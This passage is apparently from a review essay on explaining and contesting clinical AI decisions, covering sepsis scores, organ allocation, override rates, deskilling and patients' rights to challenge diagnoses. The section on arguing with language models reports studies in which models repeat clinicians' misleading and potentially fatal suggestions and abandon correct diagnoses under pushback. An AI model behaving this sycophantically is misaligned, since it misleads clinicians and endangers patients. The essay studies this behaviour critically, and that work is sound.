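In *“Just” accuracy?*, Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) argue that London's view fails when a treatment is scarce. Accuracy helps get the most benefit from scarce resources, but fairness also depends on how people make the decision, and the patients who lose out are entitled to reasons. They draw on Norman Daniels's idea of "accountability for reasonableness", which requires those who ration care to publish their rationale and provide a way to revise decisions.

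In liver transplantation, for example, most countries have for about two decades given priority to the patients most likely to die while waiting, using a formula based on three blood-test results. A newer British system uses 28 items, seven about the donor and 21 about the recipient, to direct each liver to the person in whom it should last longest. This system is harder to follow, but people can still work out how much each item counts. Neural networks match donors and recipients more accurately but cannot show how much each item counts. Even if developers leave out a patient's ethnicity or home address, the network may still infer this information from a combination of clinical details.

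Da Silva replies that fairness requires good reasons for decisions and opportunities to challenge them, and that institutions can often provide both without explaining how a tool works. Public opinion also offers Rueda and colleagues limited support. In one study they cite, most jurors on citizens' juries preferred accuracy to explainability when AI was used for kidney transplants, though not for criminal justice. Rueda and colleagues respond that a referendum cannot settle an ethical question.

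Separating the decision rule from the estimates it uses resolves part of the disagreement. The public can understand and dispute the rule "Livers should go to the people in whom they will last longest", whatever method produces the estimates. Hidden unfairness is also easier to find by comparing groups of patients than by reading explanations, as with the algorithm that used healthcare costs as a substitute for illness.

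However, a patient near the bottom of the waiting list also has an interest in knowing that the estimate used the right facts about her. With a neural network, her doctor could correct a wrong blood result and run the calculation again, but would not know which results were most worth checking. This is a better reason to explain individual outputs than the argument from consent, because a patient who doubts a recommendation for surgery can decline it, whereas she cannot decline her place on a waiting list.

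Rueda and colleagues would allow opaque models in some cases. If there are three livers and only three compatible patients, they see little objection to using the most accurate model to match livers to patients, because every patient receives one.

### Telling patients what went wrong

Under the UK's statutory duty of candour, healthcare organisations must tell patients about certain safety incidents, apologise and give an account of the known facts. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (Ibrahim and Hudson, 2026) argues that an opaque system can prevent them from doing this properly. It proposes a presumption against such systems in high-risk care if clinicians will foreseeably be unable to justify their decisions to patients.

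An invented case illustrates the problem with opaque systems. A 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department feeling unwell, tired and slightly confused. The triage software classifies her as low risk for sepsis, so staff see other patients first, and hours later she goes into septic shock. A review finds that the model gave a lot of weight to a fast pulse, and that the beta-blockers she takes had slowed hers. But nobody can discover why the model discounted her confusion, and the company refuses to disclose how the model works.

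Ibrahim and Hudson do not expect doctors to know everything. Medicine is full of uncertainty, but they think it matters morally whether the answer is merely unknown or whether a company has designed a system that prevents anyone from finding it. After an incident, they want clinicians to be able to tell the patient:

- which clinical facts mainly drove the output
- the reasoning behind it, in medical terms
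- how reliable the system is for patients like her.

The hospital in their case could already tell the woman that software had rated her as low risk, that staff had delayed a senior review as a result, and that her medication had probably hidden a warning sign. Testing could show how reliable the system is for patients like her. Investigators could learn more by running her record through the model again with a faster pulse, and then with severe instead of mild confusion. They would need a working copy of the version used that day, but not an explanation of its internal calculations.

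The company's refusal is a problem of secrecy, which a hospital can deal with before buying the software. Ibrahim and Hudson sensibly want companies to be legally required to supply the tools for an investigation. Their duty-of-candour argument therefore makes a strong case for records and access, but a weaker one for rejecting all models that nobody can interpret.

They want high-risk systems to have "robust explanatory functionality", but they also warn that common post-hoc methods can be unstable, unfaithful to the model and open to manipulation, and they don't resolve this difficulty. Few complex models could meet the requirement for robust explanations, which makes simpler models more attractive.

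### Rudin's alternative

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects both opaque models and post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions. As Gerdes recounts, she argues that an explanation of a black box must be partly wrong, since an explanation that matched it perfectly would be the same model. She prefers models that people can understand from the start, and she denies that such models are always less accurate. If she is right, the choice between catching 70 cases of sepsis and catching 65 may be unnecessary.

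Blackman and Veerapen think that mathematics is against her. Interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, so:

best accuracy of any model ≥ best accuracy of any interpretable model

This is true, but it proves less than they suggest. The two sides of the formula can be equal, in which case requiring interpretability does not reduce accuracy. The formula also concerns the best models that could exist, while developers must find a model using limited data. A very flexible model can fit the quirks of one hospital's records and then do badly elsewhere, so the simpler model may be more accurate in practice. Blackman and Veerapen reply that developers can guard against this by holding back some of their data for testing. That helps, but data from the same hospital will contain many of the same quirks.

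The evidence on whether opaque models are more accurate varies with the task. Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke-prediction model that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods and was as easy to read as an ordinary clinical score. For liver matching, the neural networks did better. Amann and colleagues expect traditional methods to be less accurate for many uses, though they acknowledge Rudin's view that the difference may come from poor modelling.

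Version 2 of the Epic sepsis model, which uses many decision trees, did better than version 1, a weighted sum. But Epic also changed the definition of sepsis and let hospitals train the model on their own patients, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra complexity helped, or whether the result is evidence against Rudin. Measuring the effect of complexity would require fitting a weighted sum to the same data and target as version 2.

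People who can read a model can also find errors that accuracy tests miss. Blackman and Veerapen describe the debate over a model that learned to treat asthma as protection against severe pneumonia. Patients with asthma had done better because hospitals gave them aggressive intensive care. The model could therefore have passed a test on past records, but a hospital that used it to decide which patients to send home might have withheld the care that had protected those with asthma.

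London answers that the model was predicting deaths under usual care, and that even a simple system would have learned the danger of asthma if given data on treatment as well. He is right about the cause, but somebody has to notice the problem before anyone can correct it. A doctor who saw asthma lowering the predicted risk would notice it immediately.

Rudin's position is therefore most convincing for models that use a modest number of items from a patient's record, each with a clear meaning. It is harder to apply to language models and to scans, where a model has to combine thousands of pixels. A reasonable rule for high-stakes uses would require developers to build a good interpretable model for comparison and publish the difference in accuracy. A hospital could then see whether the opaque model really detected more cases of sepsis, and decide whether detecting, say, five more in every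 hundred justified using a score nobody could explain.

### Decision support and automated decisions

Blackman and Veerapen think many supporters of an explainability requirement confuse decision support with automated decision-making. A patient has nobody to ask for reasons when opaque software decides who gets a treatment, but can question a clinician who decides after weighing the software's output with everything else. One writer they quote fears that patients lose their autonomy when a system's probabilities turn into prescriptions. Durán and Jongsma reply that the problem in such a case is the lack of choice, which would be just as bad if everyone understood the calculation.

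Blackman and Veerapen also complain that critics write as though clinicians would have only the software to guide them. They conclude that the arguments so far rule out opaque systems that decide alone, but not those that advise a clinician.

Their distinction is clearer in theory than in a busy hospital. A physician who must approve a long list of outputs may be deciding only in name, and the nurse in Nevada received a sepsis alert as an order from a senior colleague. On the surgical ward, nobody weighed the score of 31 against anything else. Hospitals and regulators should therefore look at how much time and freedom clinicians actually have, whatever the product's label says. An explanation may do little good in these conditions, because a doctor who has no time to question a recommendation also has no time to read the reasons for it, and needs fewer patients or a colleague to share the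 checking.

The two sides also use the word "explanation" differently. For Amann and colleagues, consent requires at least a description of the system's inputs, outputs and training. Several opponents who argue that explainability is unnecessary agree that patients may need this information, but they call it "transparency", so the disagreement on this point is almost entirely about terminology.

### How explanations can shift blame

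Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) warn in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that post-hoc explanations can make it harder to hold people accountable, although supporters often expect them to make it easier. People blame one another partly for the reasons they acted on. If software appears to give reasons, it may seem to deserve blame itself, drawing attention away from the company that built it.

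Explanations can also make the people affected by a decision seem to have more control than they do. A borrower who learns that she was refused a loan because she has too little collateral may still be unable to get one. Similarly, a patient waiting for a liver gains no control by learning that she would rank higher if she were younger. Lima and colleagues fear that companies will use explanations to create this impression and shift some of the blame onto the people affected.

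Clinicians run a similar risk. In the Michigan experiment, the heat maps from the biased model highlighted bones instead of lungs, yet most of the loss in clinicians' accuracy remained. If a real patient came to harm, the developer could say that the map had shown the doctor what was wrong. She would then be even more of a liability sink than if she had been given no explanation, since she could no longer claim that she had no way of knowing.

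Lima and colleagues infer that explanations make people blame software more for harm. The studies they cite found that people blamed software, but did not test whether explanations increased that blame. Their argument also concerns software that makes decisions, so it applies less directly when a doctor has the final say. Withholding explanations is hardly safer, because a company can also use an opaque model to avoid responsibility.

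Lima and colleagues do not oppose explainability itself. They prefer interpretable models, partly because developers who can understand a model while building it have less excuse for its errors. They also want binding regulation, since companies could offer superficial explanations to avoid it. Any rule that requires explanations should make clear that showing a doctor an explanation does not transfer the developer's or the hospital's responsibilities to her.

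### What to explain, and to whom

A requirement to explain could mean explaining a single output, the model as a whole, its testing or its deployment. Different people need different explanations, and only some of these are impossible to give when the model is opaque.

| What to explain | Who most needs it | What they need to know | Can a hospital provide it for an opaque model? |
|---|---|---|---|
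| One output | The clinician, and a patient whose care depends on it | Which facts about the patient mattered and which were missing | Only approximately |
| The model | Developers, hospital technical teams and investigators | Its inputs, its target and how it learned | Yes, except for the full calculation |
| Its testing | Purchasing committees, regulators and clinicians | How often it is wrong, and for which patients | Yes |
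| Its deployment | Patients, families and staff | Where it runs, who set the threshold and who must act on the output | Yes |

There is little reason to exempt any high-risk system from requirements to explain its testing and deployment and describe the model in general terms. Providing this information does not reduce accuracy, and it would address much of what supporters of required explainability say about consent and candour. A hospital can describe a model's purpose and error rates without publishing its weights, which addresses the objection companies may raise that disclosure exposes trade secrets.

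Explaining a single output is harder, and the case for it depends on the stakes. Gerdes describes a Danish hospital group that uses an opaque algorithm to score knee arthritis and help sort patients whom family doctors have referred for MRI scans. She regards this use as low risk. Ibrahim and Hudson would also accept an opaque tool that predicts missed appointments, where the worst result might be an unnecessary text message. They would demand much more from a tool that decides how soon a doctor sees a patient with possible sepsis.

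The need for an explanation also depends on whether the clinician can check the output another way. The lung radiologists could enlarge the scan and look for a nodule themselves, so they didn't need the tool's reasons. The Duke nurses often had little else to check when a score rose early. For higher-stakes systems, Gerdes would combine thorough testing in real clinics with a post-hoc explanation that is useful even if incomplete. This is reasonable if the hospital tells staff that the explanation is an approximation, and staff use it to decide what to check rather than as proof that the output is right.

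Doctors and developers also need different explanations, since a list of model parameters may help a developer but mean nothing to a doctor. Blackman and Veerapen think that explanations should be written for the clinician, who can then put them into plain words for the patient, as she does with a laboratory result. That works for a recommendation she has seen. But when a score stays below the threshold and no alert appears, she may have nothing to pass on, so the hospital has to tell patients that the software is running.

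## How can a clinician contest a recommendation?

Suppose the junior doctor on the surgical ward had opened the man's record at half past one, seen the score of 27 and thought it too low. He could have ordered blood tests or phoned a senior colleague, but he could not have had the score reconsidered, and he had nobody to tell that it might be wrong about surgical patients. He would have needed an answer about this man within the hour, while the question of how the system scores similar patients could have waited a few weeks, as long as someone was there to receive it.

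### Building systems to be challenged

Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli (2020), in *Shaping Our Tools*, argue that software for professionals should be contestable, not just transparent or explainable. An explanation is usually a fixed message, so a user who disagrees with it has to go elsewhere, such as to an appeals process. Mulligan and colleagues want people to be able to question and correct a system while working with it. Their main example is software that helps lawyers find relevant documents for a lawsuit, but they make the same argument about medicine.

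Hirsch and colleagues, who worked on a machine-learning tool for assessing and training psychotherapists, recommend that developers introduce a system in stages, starting with expert users who have been encouraged to criticise it. Users should be able to break an overall score into its parts and trace each prediction back to what produced it. They should also be able to ask questions and record disagreement, so that the people running the system can spot patterns that might harm vulnerable patients. Mulligan and colleagues add that professionals should set thresholds where the system is used, and that these should stay visible.

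On the surgical ward, the doctor might then have seen the score of 27 beside the pulse and temperature that went into it, the time of the last blood test, and the alert threshold of 35. He could have marked the score as too low and typed "bowel surgery four days ago, no recent bloods". His message would have had to reach both a senior doctor or outreach nurse, who could have examined the patient that night, and someone on the technical team, who could have counted similar messages about other surgical patients. The hospital could have changed the threshold, but only the developer could have corrected a fault in the model.

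Mulligan and colleagues suggest building post-hoc explanation methods into interactive tools to trace an output to its inputs, but these tools would have the same weaknesses as the methods. A timestamped list of the data a model received, however, requires no explanation method. A doctor who sees that the software used yesterday's blood count, or another patient's weight, has a reason to distrust the score without knowing how the model works.

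Feeding disagreement back into the system is risky because clinicians can be wrong. Mulligan and colleagues hope that professionals, as well as data, will train these systems. But in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, the expert panel thought most responses to red-signal advice were unjustified, so a system that learned from every response would have learned many mistakes. Someone therefore has to judge each disagreement before the system learns from it. Mulligan and colleagues describe contestable design as a research agenda, and their argument does not rest on any clinical trial.

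### Why an override button is not enough

Most clinical systems already let users override them. In *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026) consider human oversight superficial if the person responsible lacks training, time, information about the system or the authority to challenge it. A clinician also needs protection from penalty and a reviewer who will respond. Each of these conditions was missing in at least one of the studies described earlier.

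| What the clinician needs | An example of its absence | Who can provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Bone-age radiologists could not find out whether their tool relied on the wrist or the fingers | The developer and the hospital's technical team |
| Time | Breast radiologists spent under three minutes on most patients and dismissed the tool's marks at a glance | Administrators |
| Skill | Inexperienced radiologists rated only a fifth of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong | Senior clinicians and training programmes |
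| Authority | A nurse in Nevada received a sepsis alert as an instruction from a senior colleague | Clinical leaders |
| Protection from penalty | Emergency physicians at Duke feared lawsuits if they declined treatment and the patient developed sepsis | Employers, insurers and lawmakers |
| A reviewer | Transplant physicians could override an alert, but it came back at the next prescription | The committee that runs the system |

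Recording disagreement can make the problem of penalties worse, because the record also contains information about the clinician. Hirsch and colleagues warned that managers could use their psychotherapy tool as a "blunt assessment tool", which would harm therapists and patients. A hospital that ranks its doctors by how often they override the software will probably get fewer overrides, whether or not they are justified.

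### What override rates can show

Some hospitals already count overrides. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch et al., 2025) examined about 1,500 different alerts that interrupted staff at Mayo Clinic, a large American health system, in the first half of 2023, excluding warnings about drug interactions and drug allergies. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode them about 95% of the time, compared with an average of 75% for the remaining alerts.

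These figures seem to reflect problems with the alerts more than carelessness among staff. The most frequent alerts were reminders based on written rules, and around half of the interruptions concerned regulations and compliance. Staff overrode 99% of the reminders that a patient's home medicines were unverified, which appeared when a physician opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Nurses overrode 98% of the reminders to consider a suicide assessment, which appeared when a patient's record listed a condition such as depression, even if the patient had come in for something else. Nurses could not act on this reminder from the alert itself.

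Overrides of a third alert, about patients who were not under the right infection precautions, rose sharply in April 2023. A technical group found no error in its logic. Interviews revealed that Mayo had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks around then. At the site with the most overrides, many bedside nurses were new, and they regarded checking on isolation as the job of the infection-control staff, the alert's original intended users. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending the alert silently to those staff instead of interrupting nurses. The nurses' disagreement reached people who could change the system only because a team looked for the pattern and then asked about it.

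A high override rate can be a sign of good judgement. In the Michigan audit of the Epic sepsis model, about one alert in eight was correct, so a doctor who judged every alert correctly would have overridden about seven in eight.

A low override rate is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations on each of two wards, including 100 wrong ones per ward, and clinicians on each ward override 100. On the first ward they reject 90 wrong recommendations and 10 right ones, and on the second they reject 10 wrong ones and 90 right ones. Both wards have an override rate of 10%, but clinicians follow 10 wrong recommendations on the first and 90 on the second. Somebody has to review the patients' records to tell the wards apart. Al Wahsh and colleagues did not judge whether overrides were right, so their percentages show which alerts need attention but not how good the staff's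 judgment was. The most useful signal in their data was a sudden change.

### When to ask a colleague

A doctor who disagrees with a system's recommendation can ask another doctor if there is time. In *"I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor"* (2022), the philosophers Hendrik Kempt, Jan-Christoph Heilinger and Saskia Nagel discuss cases where the physician and the software reach different diagnoses and neither has made an obvious mistake. They worry that the burden of proof will shift to the physician, who will have to justify departing from the software's diagnosis. Kempt and Nagel had already proposed a "rule of disagreement" for such cases, under which the software serves as the second opinion and another physician is consulted only if it conflicts with the opinion of the doctor in charge.

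The rule saves specialists' time when the doctor and the software agree, and it gives a doctor who disagrees a colleague to talk to. Unlike the software, the colleague can also examine the patient.

Sending disagreements to a second doctor does not catch mistakes that the first doctor and the system share. Suppose a doctor and a system each get 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no diagnoses wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 180 patients, all of whom get a second doctor, and both be wrong about only 10. But if the doctor sees the system's answer first and accepts half of its 100 errors, the number of unreviewed mistakes rises from 10 to 50. The rule therefore works much better if the doctor writes down a diagnosis before seeing the system's answer.

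*When Doctors and AI Interact* describes a doctor who misses a cancer because the imaging system did not indicate one. The rule would not have required a second opinion, because the doctor and the system agreed. It also would not have required one on the surgical ward, where the doctor thought the man was in pain and the score triggered no alarm.

The rule could also take up a lot of staff time. The radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed usually differed from their tools at first, so a strict version would have sent most of their patients to a second reader. A medical student interviewed for *Novel Blended Learning on Artificial Intelligence for Medical Students* expected to go back to the senior physician if an AI system gave an unexpected result nobody could explain, which would cancel any time saved. A tired doctor at night also has a reason to agree with the tool, because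 disagreeing requires a phone call. A hospital could reduce that temptation by having someone review a random sample of agreements as well.

Di Palma and colleagues propose a more selective approach that treats disagreement as a diagnostic signal. The clinician first checks the inputs, looks for missing information and asks whether the system was meant for this kind of patient, then seeks a second opinion or another test if the stakes justify it. Many disagreements would end at the first step, when someone finds an out-of-date blood result. A colleague giving a second opinion should form it before seeing the software's output, because a wrong output could sway both doctors. If waiting would be dangerous, as it often is with sepsis, the doctor may have to start treatment before the colleague arrives.

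### Arguing with a language model

A clinician can tell a language model that it is wrong and why, which she cannot do with a sepsis score. This makes language models seem like the most contestable systems in medicine. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond to such objections.

The study tested 21 versions of eight models, some of them at several settings, on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each version first worked through a case alone. It was then given the case again with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to carry out its own analysis. In one condition, the clinician was an expert whose list included the correct diagnosis. In another, the list left out the correct diagnosis and recommended steps that an inexperienced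 clinician might plausibly take, some of them harmful.

After seeing the expert's notes, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of that gain probably came from copying, since the expert's list contained the answer. After seeing the misleading notes, they included it 5.4 points less often. GPT-4o's rate fell the most, by almost 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell. The models also repeated harmful suggestions. Independent clinicians had rated some of the misleading steps as potentially fatal, and GPT-4o repeated 78% of these at least once over 20 runs.

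Lopez and colleagues point out that a clinician may not notice this, because the model presents her own ideas as independent analysis. AI Consult also runs on GPT-4o, so its advice in the Kenyan trial may have been biased towards what the clinician had already written in the record, even if most of it was sound.

The researchers also tested each model by arguing against its leading diagnosis. GPT-4o switched every time when it was wrong and they argued for the correct diagnosis, and 97% of the time when it was right and they argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with extended reasoning switched far less often, in 26.3% of the cases where it was wrong and 6.2% of those where it was right.

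These figures give a rough idea of what a model's agreement is worth. Suppose a doctor disputes a model's diagnosis, and in such disputes she is right half the time. If the model then comes round to her view, the chance that she is right is:

- GPT-4o: 100 / (100 + 97) ≈ 51%
- GPT-5 with extended reasoning: 26.3 / (26.3 + 6.2) ≈ 81%

A clinician learns almost nothing from GPT-4o's agreement. GPT-5's agreement is useful, but she will seldom get it, because the model kept its wrong answer in nearly three-quarters of the cases where the argument against it was correct. Giving reasons did not always make a model more likely to change its answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned a correct diagnosis 43% of the time when the researchers gave reasons for the wrong one, and 74% of the time when they only asserted it.

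A doctor's question can change a model's answer even if she doesn't suggest another diagnosis. Di Palma and colleagues cite an evaluation of ten language models in which researchers asked "Are you sure?" without giving any new clinical information. Overall accuracy fell because the models changed more correct answers to wrong ones than the reverse. In *ROUNDS* (2026), the same wrong diagnosis lowered models' accuracy more when it came from a clinician than from a lay person.

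*The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) measured the accuracy of nine models before and after three rounds of pushback from a patient. The models that started out more accurate lost no less accuracy than the others, so hospitals cannot assume that better models will prevent this loss.

Arguing with a model is therefore a poor substitute for independent review. A colleague who examines the patient brings evidence that did not come from the doctor, and can also take responsibility for the decision or ask the hospital to change the system. If the model changes its answer when the doctor objects, it may only be repeating her opinion. The change also applies only to that conversation, so the next doctor with a similar patient may get the original mistake. The exchange is more useful when the doctor adds a fact the model lacked, such as a drug that slows the pulse, because the new answer can then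 be based on more than her insistence.

Lopez and colleagues recommend asking a model that is easily swayed for its own list of diagnoses before entering any opinion. If the clinician has also privately reached her own conclusion first, the two opinions stay independent until she compares them. The researchers also tried adding a sentence in which the clinician said she was not confident in her reasoning. In the three models they tested, this recovered most or all of the performance lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of expert ones. However, no wording reliably stopped GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions.

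### Whether the skill to disagree survives

Contesting a recommendation assumes that doctors can still do the task without the software. The best-known evidence that they may lose this ability comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied software used in Poland to mark possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy. Sánchez found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss.

The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four centres performed without the software. In the three months before the centres introduced it, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% of 648 procedures. This drop of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients and unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the researchers did not assign patients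 or doctors at random, so a change in the kinds of patients treated without the software could explain some or all of it.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had similar software, while they used it and after it was taken away. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

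| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that neither group performed significantly better or worse after using the software than before. The trial could have missed a modest decline because it included so few doctors, and some of the inexperienced ones performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

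The two studies may not contradict each other. The Polish doctors worked in centres where the software had become routine, and they may have been less alert when they worked without it. The Norwegian doctors had lost it altogether and knew they had to rely on themselves. Nobody has tested this explanation. Neither study directly measured disagreement with the software, but a doctor who no longer spots growths unaided will not notice when the software misses one. A hospital could monitor this skill by scheduling some procedures without the software and comparing each doctor's results over time.

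### A record of each step

If a doctor challenges a recommendation, a reviewer needs to know what information the system had at the time. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, a system for emergency and intensive care designed to keep such a record. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every option on a list, such as possible diagnoses or tests. A separate program then applies fixed rules, for example ordering a test if its probability reaches 0.5. The system logs the question, the patient information available at that point, all the probabilities and the rule.

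In one case, a patient had pain in the upper right abdomen soon after gallbladder removal. The system first gave an inflamed gallbladder a probability of 0.89, although the patient no longer had a gallbladder, and gave the correct diagnosis, a blood clot in the lung, only 0.05. The probability of a clot rose to 0.45 after an abdominal scan and to 0.96 after a chest scan. A doctor reading the log could have objected to the first step immediately.

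A reviewer can also remove a piece of evidence and run the decision again. When Bao and colleagues withheld two blood tests for pancreatitis, accuracy fell by 54 percentage points among the pancreatitis patients who had received those tests, so the system did depend on them. Removing evidence is a better check than asking a language model for its reasons, because the answer may leave out what mattered. It still doesn't show why the model attached a particular probability to a particular set of facts.

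Bao and colleagues ran the system on the records of 546 past emergency admissions to a Boston hospital, and it diagnosed 86.5% correctly. It was confident in 269 of its diagnoses, and only four of those were wrong. In each of the four, its confidence had jumped after a single imaging report, and removing the report corrected the diagnosis in three. But the researchers knew which cases to investigate because they already had the right answers, whereas a doctor on duty would have seen four confident diagnoses that looked like the other 265.

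The system would have passed the remaining 277 patients to a clinician. It had diagnosed 67 of them wrongly, so the clinician would have found an error in about one case in four. She would also have had a lot to read, because the model answered an average of 233 questions per patient. The log covers only the options on the system's lists, so a clinician cannot tell from it when someone forgot to include the right one.

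Because the test used old records, it could not show how clinicians would use the log, how much their reviews would cost or whether patients would benefit. Bao and colleagues call for trials in working hospitals to find out. Such trials should include some misleading imaging reports and measure how often doctors on shift find them in the log before acting on the diagnosis.

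## How can a patient contest a recommendation?

The junior doctor on the surgical ward could have opened the record and disagreed with the score, but his patient did not know there was one. The patient could have told a nurse that he felt worse. He could not have objected to the threshold of 35 because nobody had mentioned it to him, and by half past seven he was too confused to object to anything.

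Patients and clinicians may also want to contest different things. A doctor mainly needs to know whether to act on an output, but a patient may accept the output and still object to the use of her private records, or to the hospital relying on software for a job she thought a nurse was doing.

### Ploug and Holm's proposal

In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm (2020) argue that explainability for patients should mean "effective contestability", so that a hospital has explained a diagnosis well enough when the patient can challenge it on informed grounds. They think a right merely to say "I disagree" is empty, because the patient would have nothing to base her disagreement on. Mulligan and colleagues wanted professionals to be able to question software while using it, whereas Ploug and Holm ask what a patient can demand once software has contributed to her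 diagnosis.

They identify four things she should be able to contest:

- **Data:** her records may be wrong, out of date or more private than she would like.
- **Bias:** the system may treat people like her unfairly.
- **Performance:** the system may be wrong about her. Its general error rate cannot tell her whether it is, so she also needs to know what the diagnosis rests on, what the alternatives are and what would change it.
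- **Division of labour:** her doctor may be doing too little of the work, or the software too much.

From these they derive thirteen items of information. The table applies them to the sepsis case.

| Information | What the hospital could tell the man's family | Does it need a view inside the model? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Types of data | Pulse, temperature, any blood results and other entries | No |
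| 2. Sources of data | His electronic record, including the nurses' observations | No |
| 3. Training data | The developer's original data and this hospital's past patients | No |
| 4. Who labelled the data | Who decided which past patients had sepsis, and by what definition | No |
| 5. Tests for bias | Whether anyone compared results by age, sex or ethnicity | No |
| 6. Performance | How many sepsis cases the score misses at a threshold of 35 | No |
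| 7. How testers measured it | On which patients, and when | No |
| 8. Key inputs | What held his score at 31 | Yes, for a full answer |
| 9. Alternatives | The score rates only sepsis, and the doctor suspected pain | No |
| 10. What would change the result | The score updated every 15 minutes and would trigger an alert at 35 | No |
| 11. The software's role | It ran in the background and alerted staff only above the threshold | No |
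| 12. The staff's role | A doctor saw him once, and nobody was watching scores below 35 | No |
| 13. Legal responsibility | Who answers in law for the doctor's care, the threshold and the product | No |

Only item 8 clearly requires someone to see how the model calculates the score. A fuller answer to item 10 would include which changes in his condition would have brought the score to 35, but the technical team could find these by rerunning his record with different readings. The hospital could have prepared most of the other answers before he was admitted. Item 12 is probably the most important to the family, and it has nothing to do with how the model works.

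Ploug and Holm do not expect hospitals to give all this information to every patient, since most will be satisfied with their doctor's explanation. Hospitals must always tell patients only that software gave advice and that the doctor used it. Developers and hospitals must be able to provide the rest on request, and hospitals must train staff to help patients understand it. It is slightly unclear whether even the minimum duty applies on the surgical ward, since the score never produced an alert for the doctor to use. It would be odd if patients had a right to know when the software gave an alert but not when it gave none, because a missed case gives a patient just as much reason to complain.

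All thirteen items are information, and information alone does not get a decision reconsidered. The list does not provide for a reviewer or a deadline. Their later chapter, *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics* (2021), partly fills this gap. It expands the list to fourteen items and says the right to contest must rest on moral values, protect patients effectively, be proportionate to the burden it places on other people, and form part of a general right to contest medical decisions. If nobody had to respond to a patient's challenge, the right would not protect patients effectively.

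### Is contestability cheaper than explainability?

Ploug and Holm claim that contestability requires less than "simulatability", the strictest form of explainability, which requires that a person could work through every step of the model's calculation in a reasonable time. This is true of the calculation, but contestability requires more in other respects, so a hospital can meet either requirement without meeting the other. For example, a hospital that used a logistic regression with published weights would satisfy simulatability, but could still be unable to say who had labelled the training data, whether anyone had tested for bias, or whose job it was to look at the scores.

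Ploug and Holm also claim that contestability does not reduce accuracy, whatever kind of model the hospital uses. They are right about twelve of the thirteen items, because describing how a model was tested does not change the model. But if item 8 requires the hospital to give the true reasons for an individual score, the hospital may have to choose a simpler model, which could catch 65 cases of sepsis instead of 70. If an approximate explanation is enough, accuracy is unaffected, but the patient may contest reasons that the model never used. Ploug and Holm underestimate this problem when they describe item 8 as a weak demand. Contestability also takes staff time and training, which they accept as necessary for any form of transparency.

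Ploug and Holm also claim that their framework sets no double standard. Doctors can be biased and mistaken, and nobody can fully reconstruct how a doctor reached a diagnosis, so patients should be able to contest human diagnoses as well. The details must differ, since it makes no sense to ask for a doctor's training data. But Ploug and Holm leave to later work what patients could ask about a doctor's diagnosis, so the claim is hard to assess for now. A hospital that has tested its sepsis score can say how often the score misses cases, but few hospitals could say how often a particular junior doctor misses them.

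Treating these systems somewhat differently from doctors may still be justified. A system's threshold affects every patient in the hospital, while a doctor's habits affect only the patients that doctor sees. Patients can also question a doctor, which they cannot do with a score.

### What patients mean by "why"

In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (2025), Ploug and Holm argue that existing explanation methods often answer a question the patient did not ask. In an example they borrow from the philosopher John Passmore, an adult asks why Jones died. The answer "all men are mortal" is true but explains nothing, because the adult already knew it. A good explanation supplies the knowledge that the person asking lacks. Telling a patient with lung cancer that decades of heavy smoking probably caused it can be a good explanation, even though a biologist could say much more about mutations.

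Even when no software is involved, doctors can give explanations that don't address what the patient wants to know. A patient who asks why her ultrasound scan involved an injection of contrast may be told that contrast reflects sound waves and makes diseased tissue look brighter. She may have wanted to know whether the doctor suspected cancer and whether the injection had side effects.

Ploug and Holm describe three states of mind that can lead a patient to ask questions about AI. She may want more certainty before a serious decision, in which case she needs to know how accurate the system is and why her doctor relied on it. She may be surprised, having expected a different diagnosis, and want to know why the doctor ruled it out. Or she may suspect that something has gone wrong. Ploug and Holm think an explanation may not be enough in this last case, because she believes the result could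 harm her and wants the power to challenge it.

Suppose the man's wife asks why there was no sepsis alert. Telling her that his score was 31 would be accurate but nearly useless. Listing the points that his pulse and temperature contributed would not help much more if she wants to know why nobody came.

Ploug and Holm are less convincing when they say that explanation methods mostly describe how a system works in general rather than why it gave one patient a particular result. LIME, one of the methods they discuss, approximates a single output by making small changes to the inputs and fitting a simple formula to what happens. The approximation may be poor, and Ploug and Holm are right that the patient usually receives an account that has been simplified twice, first by the method and then by the doctor.

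They conclude that an explanation produced by such methods will rarely affect a patient's grounds for contesting a result. But one of their own examples suggests that it could when a patient learns that the system relies heavily on a test she knows she has never had. She can see that something is wrong without understanding the model. The list of inputs suggested earlier for doctors would therefore help patients too.

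### What patients say they want

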